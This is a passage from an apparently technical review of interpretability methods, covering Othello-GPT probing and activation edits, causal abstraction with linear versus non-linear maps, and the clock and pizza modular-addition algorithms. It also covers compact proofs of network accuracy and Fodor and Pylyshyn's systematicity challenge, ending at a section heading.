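In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to produce a legal next move from the list of moves so far. The main version learned from about 20 million games of random legal moves. The input lists only the squares played, so the model is never shown the board or the colours of the discs.

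Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover.

They then used these probes to edit the model's representation of the board, adjusting the activations until the probe indicated that a chosen disc had changed colour. They compared the model's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. For boards that can occur in play, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 wrong or missing moves without the edit and 0.12 with it. Edits that produced boards no legal game can reach worked about equally well. The model cannot have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because none of its training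 games led to them. The probes were trained only to recover the board, so the effect on the model's moves was a separate test of whether the model uses that representation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the earlier linear probes had failed. The model encodes each disc relative to the player about to move, as "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if it is "mine" when Black is to move or "yours" when White is to move. Its colour is therefore the PARITY of two bits, which makes a linear probe for colour fail, just as negation does for truth. Linear probes succeeded with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues then controlled the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors to and from its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found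 that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer, so decoding the board does not show that a model works through the game one move at a time.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that they recovered the board without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found similar board features across models. This extends the probing results to more architectures, but not the results from editing activations.

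The edits are good evidence that the model trained on random games uses a representation of the board, but they don't show that it tracks every square correctly or that Othello models in general do so. Nanda and colleagues found hints that the model predicts legal moves in the endgame through several circuits, so it may not rely on the board representation alone. In behavioural tests, Vafa and colleagues also found errors in how other Othello models track the board.

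### Maps that align any network with any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated conversions, or maps. The circuit with u₁ and u₂ shows why this is a problem. It never compares c with d as a separate step, but one can define two new coordinates:

v₁ = u₁

v₂ = 1 if u₁ = u₂, otherwise 0

Since u₂ is the answer to the whole task, v₂ is 1 exactly when c = d. The map is reversible, because u₂ is 1 exactly when v₁ = v₂. On a base input with a = b and c ≠ d, u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0. Replacing v₁ with 0 from a source input gives v₁ = v₂ = 0. Converting back gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, so the circuit answers "yes", as the algorithm does. The two agree on every pair of base and source inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent. But the map, rather than the circuit, compared v₁ with v₂ and wrote the new answer into u₂.

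Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
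- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map, like an unrestricted probe, can identify the input from the activations and then compute any variable from that input. Swapping coordinates may produce a combination that no real input produces. The definition doesn't specify which activations correspond to such a combination, so one can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

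The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on small networks for a hierarchical equality task. The IIA dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

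Their second task was indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned models of every size with the algorithm, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 per cent on untrained models.

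Training affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. How simple a map can be and still work may therefore be more informative than the best IIA.

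Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow arbitrary maps, success no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another. There is no agreed way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The same problem arose with probes, and Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

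### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

An experiment in which the right answer is known supports restricting the maps. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the following task, where each xᵢ is a list of four numbers:

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and joins them with "or". Another evaluates "x₃ = x₄" and "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆" and joins these with "and". The researchers trained a separate network to follow each algorithm in its second layer, then tested each network for both algorithms.

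| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" of two brackets | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| "Or" of two brackets | the other | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| "And" of two parts | the same | about 100% | 100% |
| "And" of two parts | the other | about 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, but non-linear maps did not distinguish between the algorithms. A linear map also cannot produce the false alignment of the u₁–u₂ circuit, because no weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ shows whether they are equal.

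But the assumption that networks store information linearly can be wrong. In 2024, Csordás and others found small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length of the vector. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation, but most researchers search with linear methods and would probably miss one. Linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves, as suggested by the fact that their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

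A map can be tested on new inputs without assuming that it is linear. In their main experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could occur in both. When they used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, while the trained model contained something that carried over to new ones.

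"How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation" accepts the theorem but still defends causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues argue that even a complicated map lets an experimenter control the network in every way the algorithm describes, and that this is enough to say the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They add that an implementation in this sense may explain very little. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with untested inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, we would expect the child to be able to compare a pair of arrows too. The same prediction fails for the circuit if u₂ comes from a table of stored answers, because the table has no entries for arrows.

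Geiger and colleagues also observe that Sutter's team found suitable maps difficult to learn. This was true for the algorithm that begins by copying the first symbol, where the IIA stayed around 50 per cent. But the team learned maps for the other algorithms, including some maps on untrained networks, so this difficulty does not reliably prevent false alignments.

The defence is convincing as an account of explanation, but it means that a high IIA alone no longer shows which algorithm a network follows. Anyone who claims that a model uses a rule has to state which maps they allowed and show that the alignment predicts behaviour on new inputs.

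### Several algorithms that pass the same test

More than one algorithm can fit the same network, even with simple maps. In the network with h₁ to h₄, the variable "a ≠ b" passes every test that "a = b" passes, because it is the same variable with its labels reversed. An algorithm that computes only "a = b" separately and does the rest in one step also passes, because it has fewer intermediate variables to test. These alternatives are harmless because they do not contradict each other.

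Other alternatives describe different computations, like the two algorithms in the table above. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that a circuit (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and that an algorithm can fit several circuits. This is a problem both for researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network and for those who isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

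*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The test creates variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the two models cannot be distinguished this way and 0 if a model's own variants are always closer.

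The researchers tried this on 600 transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers followed six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between models that followed the same procedure, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models. For indirect object identification, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

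This method lets researchers study a small model and apply the result to a larger one that has the same interpretation. It does not show which description of the small model is correct. It also requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, and a mistake in identifying them affects the score.

### A symbolic description of a network's vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks store symbols together with their positions. They describe a structure as a set of fillers, such as the letters of a list, each in a role, such as "first" or "second". Their method, DISCOVER, works as follows:

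1. Choose a set of roles and give each filler and each role a vector.
2. Combine each filler's vector with its role's vector by multiplication (the tensor product), add the results for all pairs, and apply one linear transformation.
3. Train these vectors and the transformation so that the formula's output comes as close as possible to the network's own activations.
4. Put the formula's output in place of the activations, run the rest of the network, and count how often the whole answer is right.

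A table listing the network's activations for every input would also pass step 4, so the result matters only because the formula is so restricted. If the roles are positions from the left and E is the vector for a list, it implies that

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ).

In the first experiment, recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, the formula preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the answers in each of ten networks. It worked poorly with positions from the left alone, as did a formula that recorded the letters without their order. Across four architectures and three tasks, the formula with positions from both ends always preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the answers on average. The formula without order also worked well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which does not depend on their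 input order.

The researchers then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced the activations for the variable part of the input in all 25 layers. When the replacements used roles tailored to each task, such as "adjective of the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on average.

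McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of the structure by subtracting the vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another filler in the same role. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The 31 types of edit succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

| Edit in GPT-OSS-20b | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
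| Change which Python function the program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change the filler there. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the activations at later words, so the model appears to spread information about structure over many positions. Unlike DAS, DISCOVER does not learn from the outcomes of interventions, so the successful edits are an independent test of the description.

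A further test shows whether roles and fillers combine systematically or each pair has its own unrelated vector. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs, such as C in third place, out of DISCOVER's training and then tested the formula on lists that contained them. If pairs had unrelated vectors, the formula could place the letters from new pairs no better than chance, which is one in six for three new pairs. Average performance on lists with several new pairs was well above chance for all the letter networks except the transformers trained to interleave letters from the two ends of the list. The letter networks themselves had been trained on these pairs, so the test concerns how they store structure, not whether they can handle new combinations.

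The results support the claim that the networks use the structures tested, with some qualifications. The researchers chose the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote procedures that assign each word its role, so the experiments don't explain how the model works out the roles. Success with positions counted from both ends also doesn't show that a network uses both, because these roles include positions counted from the left as a special case. The detailed tests on reasoning and language tasks cover one language model and short inputs built from templates.

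### Controls for an intervention claim

- State the algorithm, the variable, the layer, the type of map and the number of coordinates swapped.
- Report the IIA separately for pairs on which the algorithm predicts a changed answer. Give the result of swapping random coordinates of the same number as a baseline.
- As with probes, repeat the search on an untrained network, and measure the final IIA on fresh data after choosing the best layer or size.
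- Test rival algorithms with the same map and the same amount of data. If possible, also try the method on a network that follows a known algorithm, such as a compiled one.
- Start with the simplest maps, and report how the IIA rises as they become more complex.
- Keep whole names, symbols or sentence types out of the map's training data, as well as particular sentences.
- Compare the IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy. If the model cannot do the task but the IIA is high, the map is probably doing part of the work.
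- Check that the edit leaves the algorithm's other variables unchanged, and that the edited activations resemble those the model produces on real inputs. An edit can otherwise activate a pathway that the model never uses in normal operation.

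## Proving the claim for one trained model

Behavioural tests, probes and interventions usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so they don't establish what a model does on the rest. For some trained networks, researchers can establish this by running the network on every input in the domain or by proving from its weights that it gives the right output on all of them.

### Checking every input

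If the set of possible inputs is small, the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The task has 113² = 12,769 input pairs, and a small network can process all of them within seconds. This requires no assumptions about precision, because it uses the network's actual weights and number format. Sato's test of GPT-5.2 on PARITY covered every string of up to four bits in this way.

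The number of inputs soon becomes too large to check every one. PARITY on strings of up to 20 bits has 2,097,150 inputs, which is manageable, but there are more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts.

### A network that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking".

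The final network's loss shows that it gets every one of those pairs right. If it got a pair wrong, the correct answer would have a probability of at most ½, and that pair alone would add at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. The average loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the total over the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs was 0.002.

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network adds. It treats numbers as angles:

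1. The embedding, which assigns each input symbol a list of numbers, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the 512 units of the inner layer combine these values into

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score

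   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A clock face works the same way, with 12 numbers and w = 30°. Adding 10 and 5 starts with the angles 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which are the values for 90°, or 3 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

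With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the next-best answer 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6, so small errors in the network's arithmetic don't change which answer scores highest.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

The weights and activations fit this algorithm closely:

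| Part of the network | Finding |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Only 6 of 56 possible frequencies have a noticeable size, and later parts of the network use 5 of them. |
| Weights from the 512 units to the 113 scores | Sines and cosines of the five frequencies reproduce them with a residual below 0.55% of their size. |
| Activations of the units, measured along those sines and cosines | Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93 to 98% of the variation. |
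| Scores for all answers to all pairs | A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation. |

Nanda and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the network, a method called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. They also halved the loss by keeping only the part of the unit activations in the ten directions that the output weights use for the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. When they kept only the part outside those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73).

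This is strong evidence about the method, but it doesn't prove that the network follows the algorithm exactly, since the fits are approximate. It also doesn't explain how the inner units, which compute max(0, z) of a weighted sum z, produce the products in step 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes that the inner layer carries out a form of numerical integration.

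The researchers also used the algorithm to follow the network during training. The scores began to depend on the five frequencies after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, training removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped only then. Before that drop, a behavioural test would have missed the mechanism that was already forming.

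### The clock and the pizza

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying sines and cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The standard transformer used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the "clock", but the other used one they call the "pizza":

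1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Take the point halfway between them.
3. Find the direction of this midpoint from the centre, double its angle and read off the answer.

For 10 and 5 on the clock face, the midpoint is at 225°. Doubling that gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. A midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, at 45°, would also give 90° when doubled. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name.

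The midpoint of 10 and 5 is only 0.26 from the centre, so the score for the right answer is 0.26 instead of 1. In general, the pizza's scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the clock's lack the first factor. If two numbers lie opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre itself and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

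Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart because each produces a different pattern in the scores the network uses to choose its answer. After they isolated a circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Small changes to a's embedding also affected that network's scores in nearly the same way as small changes to b's, as one would expect if the network averages the two embeddings. The similarity between the effects was 0.99, where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.33 in the standard transformer.

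Checking all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 would not show which algorithm a network uses, but the algorithm affects what happens when someone changes the network. With only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely for certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that do not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

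### Proofs for inputs of every length

There are infinitely many strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, so no test can cover them all. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead proved that several trained recurrent networks are correct on inputs of every length. They found the networks with an evolutionary search that minimised description length, starting from 125,000 random networks and altering their units and connections as well as their weights.

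It used 500 training strings, with n no larger than 22, to find a network for aⁿbⁿ. The network has a single inner unit, which counts up and down like the counting cell of the hand-built LSTM. Three output units give the scores below. The network turns them into probabilities by setting negative scores to 0 and dividing the others by their sum.

| Last symbol read | Count | Score for a | Score for b | Score for the end | Prediction |
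|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (0.7) or b (0.3) |
| k-th b, with k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

The score for the end never changes. It only matters after the last b, when it is the only positive score left and dividing it by the sum of the scores gives 1. All the scores depend only on the last symbol and whether the count is above 0, so these four rows cover every position in every string of the language. This proves the predicted probabilities are right to within one millionth. The network also rejects abab, because an a has probability 0 after any b.

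Another network adds two binary numbers of any length. It reads one digit of each at a time, starting from the right, and computes

s = digit of the first number + digit of the second number + previous carry

carry = s/2, rounded down

output = s − 2 · carry

For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the first step gives s = 2, a carry of 1 and the output 0. The second step gives the same values. The third has no digits left to add, so it gives s = 1 and the output 1. The outputs, written from right to left, form 100, which is 4 in binary. The proof is by induction. The initial carry of 0 is correct, and if the carry into a step is correct, the formulas give the correct output and next carry.

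On a real computer, the proof for aⁿbⁿ holds only up to some n, because the counter grows with n and rounding eventually makes the counter fail, as it does in the hand-built LSTM. The proof for the adder still holds for numbers of any length, since s never exceeds 3 and rounding causes no errors.

Such proofs were possible because the search penalised every unit and connection. When the researchers optimised only for fit to the training data, the same search produced a network for aⁿbⁿ with 126 inner units and 299 connections, compared with 1 unit and 7 connections when they minimised description length. The weights are simple fractions, and some units use exact operations such as rounding down, so the proofs do not need to account for many small errors. Standard recurrent networks never exceeded 79.4 per cent accuracy on the test pairs for the addition task.

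The search did not always succeed. For strings in which two kinds of brackets must match, the network it found reached 99.3 per cent on a looser measure of accuracy. Lan and colleagues had built a better network for this task by hand, so the failure came from the search. They give no proof for the network the search found.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

Proving a minimum accuracy is a middle option between exhaustive checking and a complete proof by hand. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A complete check of all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

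The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention when the only other number is 39.

A compact proof uses such an explanation to replace most of the checking. It has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation C never overstates accuracy, whatever the weights:

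C(θ) ≤ accuracy of f_θ, for every θ.

The second part is to run that calculation on the trained weights. If the explanation of the network is wrong, the guarantee still holds but will probably be too low to be useful.

One of these calculations uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on related inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 40, 10, 10, 5 and 40, 22, 22, 5, then it is also right on their mixture, 40, 10, 22, 5. Checking roughly 180,000 cases therefore covers all 16.8 million inputs, and reusing intermediate results saves further work. Shorter proofs group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst member of the group every time.

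| Proof | Estimated arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path around the attention head | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

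The method in the last row saves few operations at this size but would save more in larger networks. Even 28.3 per cent is informative, because a program that always answers 63 would be right only 6.1 per cent of the time.

Proofs commonly give bounds that are too low because they find the minimum of each part of a score separately. The averaging in the table reduces this problem. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the proof has to allow for a score of −10. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. This doubled the proven accuracy without changing the networks.

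Some of the proofs replace the attention scores with a simple pattern in the size of the numbers. These proofs tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks that this pattern explained better, even when the proofs were equally long, though the correlation was moderate.

### Small errors that multiply

The shortest proofs lose accuracy mainly because they must assume that all approximation errors combine in the worst possible way. In these transformers, attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix in one network and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores.

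| Method | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply the maximum stretches of the separate matrices | 43 |
| Multiply a cheaper measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 |

In the same units, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. An error of 1.85 therefore rarely matters, but an error of 2,732 would outweigh the difference of about 440 between the scores of 0 and 63. The methods that need less computation ignore the directions in which the matrices stretch vectors. Those directions mostly don't line up, so the actual errors largely cancel out.

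The researchers found a better method that bounds the effect at 5.7 without multiplying out all four matrices. The version of this method that needs the least computation gives a bound of 97, and using it lowered the proven accuracy for the network from 63.5 to 29.3 per cent. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers. In that case, a short proof cannot rule out the worst case, even if the worst case never occurs. Estimating the typical error instead could avoid this problem, but the result would not be a proof.

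### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

A weak bound can also be a sign that an explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a general way to assess mechanistic explanations, because a more accurate explanation should let us prove a higher accuracy for the model, and a simpler one should reduce the computation the proof needs.

Networks that combine permutations show why such a test is useful. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that these networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them, and that the clock algorithm is a special case of this method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combined parts of both accounts into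 a third and used it to write compact proofs, which gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without such a bound turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failed proofs were also informative.

### Formal verification tools

Most tools for verifying neural networks certify a narrower property called local robustness. Given an input x and a distance r, they try to prove that

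f_θ(x′) has the same label as f_θ(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

For an image classifier, this might mean that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1 per cent never changes the label of one photograph. The certificate covers infinitely many inputs, but only near that photograph, and the original label may be wrong. This stability would be the wrong property to prove for PARITY, because flipping a single bit has to change the answer.

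The computation needed for an exact proof can grow exponentially with the number of units. A unit that computes max(0, z) is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. For the 512 units in the modular-addition network, that is more than 10¹⁵⁴. Within a small region of inputs, many units cannot switch, so local certificates take much less computation. But the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

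Faster tools track only the range of values each unit can take, so they may be unable to prove a true property. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each unit's range is 0 to 1, so the tool can establish only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't track that both units depend on the same x, just as the wasteful proof above didn't keep track of y.

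All these methods also need a mathematical definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write for addition, but nobody has one for an accurate summary of a news article.

### Extending the proofs to language models

The transformers in the proofs of Gross and colleagues have only 8,320 weights each, and researchers had to write the proof strategies by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate this work for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes short children's stories. The paper uses a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations of many layers.

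The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer. If ε is the largest possible error before a layer and K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, then

error after the layer ≤ K·ε + new error from this layer.

With K = 2, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10,000 after 20 layers, even if the layers added no errors of their own. Part of the error that layers add arises because the proof considers only the strongest feature affecting each unit, even when several do. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 per cent of the total input a unit receives from the features. A penalty during training raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 per cent with an increase of about 20 per cent.

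The method gives useful bounds for single inner layers of the model, but the error accumulated over the whole model is still so large that the overall bound guarantees nothing about the model's performance.

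## Whether a working example is required, and whether one is enough

A proof about one trained model shows what that model computes. It would not settle the dispute that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988, because they asked why human minds are systematic. They argued that neural networks don't explain this, even if a particular network behaves systematically.

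### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from an observation about people. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Knowing a phrase book is different, since a traveller can memorise one of its sentences and remain ignorant of all the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate" and held that no such minds exist. Their argument runs as follows:

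1. Whoever can think aRb (a stands in the relation R to b) can also think bRa.
2. This is true of everyone, so it needs an explanation.
3. If thoughts consist of parts arranged by rules, as sentences do, then aRb and bRa have the same parts and the same form. A mind equipped for one is therefore equipped for the other.
4. In a neural network, units only raise or lower one another's activations. Nothing about this requires the states for aRb and bRa to have any part in common.
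5. The mind therefore works with structured symbols, and a network can at most describe how the brain implements them.

For example, a network might have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the loved". The network could have either unit without the other, even though their labels look related.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for systematic behaviour and also for an explanation of why every mind shows it. They granted that networks can behave systematically, because a network can implement a symbol system. A single network that behaves systematically would therefore not contradict them, as Wovdt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbols.

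Others read the challenge as partly a prediction about behaviour. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the challenge implies that networks without such an implementation should fail tasks on which people succeed by combining familiar parts in new ways. On this reading, experiments can refute part of the argument. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates behaviour from representation and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about mental representations.

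### A language with four sentences

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas imagine a population whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, and may be the most efficient way to do so. But the table doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences, since a table with three entries would work just as well for a language with only three of them.

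A list can contain any selection of the four sentences, which gives 16 possible languages. Under the rule "a name, then R, then a name", a speaker's language depends only on which names the speaker knows, so only four languages are possible: no sentences, aRa alone, bRb alone, or all four. The rule excludes a speaker who has aRb but not bRa. With ten names, lists allow 2^100 languages and the rule allows 1,024.

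However, a symbol system can also have a rule that lets only *a* come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this but reply that such a rule is more complicated and would need a special justification, so symbol systems are systematic "by default". The argument is therefore weaker than it seems, because if symbol theorists can appeal to simplicity, network theorists can try to show that training or evolution favours systematic networks, though they would need evidence for this.

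### Binding names to roles with vectors

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, accepted that networks don't automatically have systematicity. In the late 1980s, he proposed a network representation that has something like the parts of a sentence. As in McCoy and colleagues' later method, each filler (such as John) and each role (such as the lover) has a vector, and the network adds up the tensor products of each filler with its role. A tensor product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other.

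Take these vectors:

John = (2, 1), Mary = (1, 3)

lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1)

For "John loves Mary", the network computes

John ⊗ lover = (2·1, 2·1, 1·1, 1·1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)

Mary ⊗ loved = (1·1, 1·(−1), 3·1, 3·(−1)) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

sum = (3, 1, 4, −2)

For "Mary loves John", the same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2). Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (3, 4) for both sentences, making them indistinguishable.

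A later layer can recover who fills each role. If the four activations are p, q, r and s, then

lover = ((p + q)/2, (r + s)/2)

loved = ((p − q)/2, (r − s)/2)

For (3, 1, 4, −2), this gives (2, 1), the vector for John, as the lover and (1, 3), the vector for Mary, as the loved. The same weights work for "Mary loves John" and for any other pair of names with vectors of this kind. These calculations are weighted sums, which networks compute easily.

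The method needs at least as many role dimensions as roles. With two-dimensional role vectors, a third role would be a combination of the other two, so the network could not recover all three fillers exactly. Nesting also makes the representation larger. If names have 100 dimensions and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, and binding that sentence to a role inside a longer one takes 10,000.

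### Why Fodor rejected this answer

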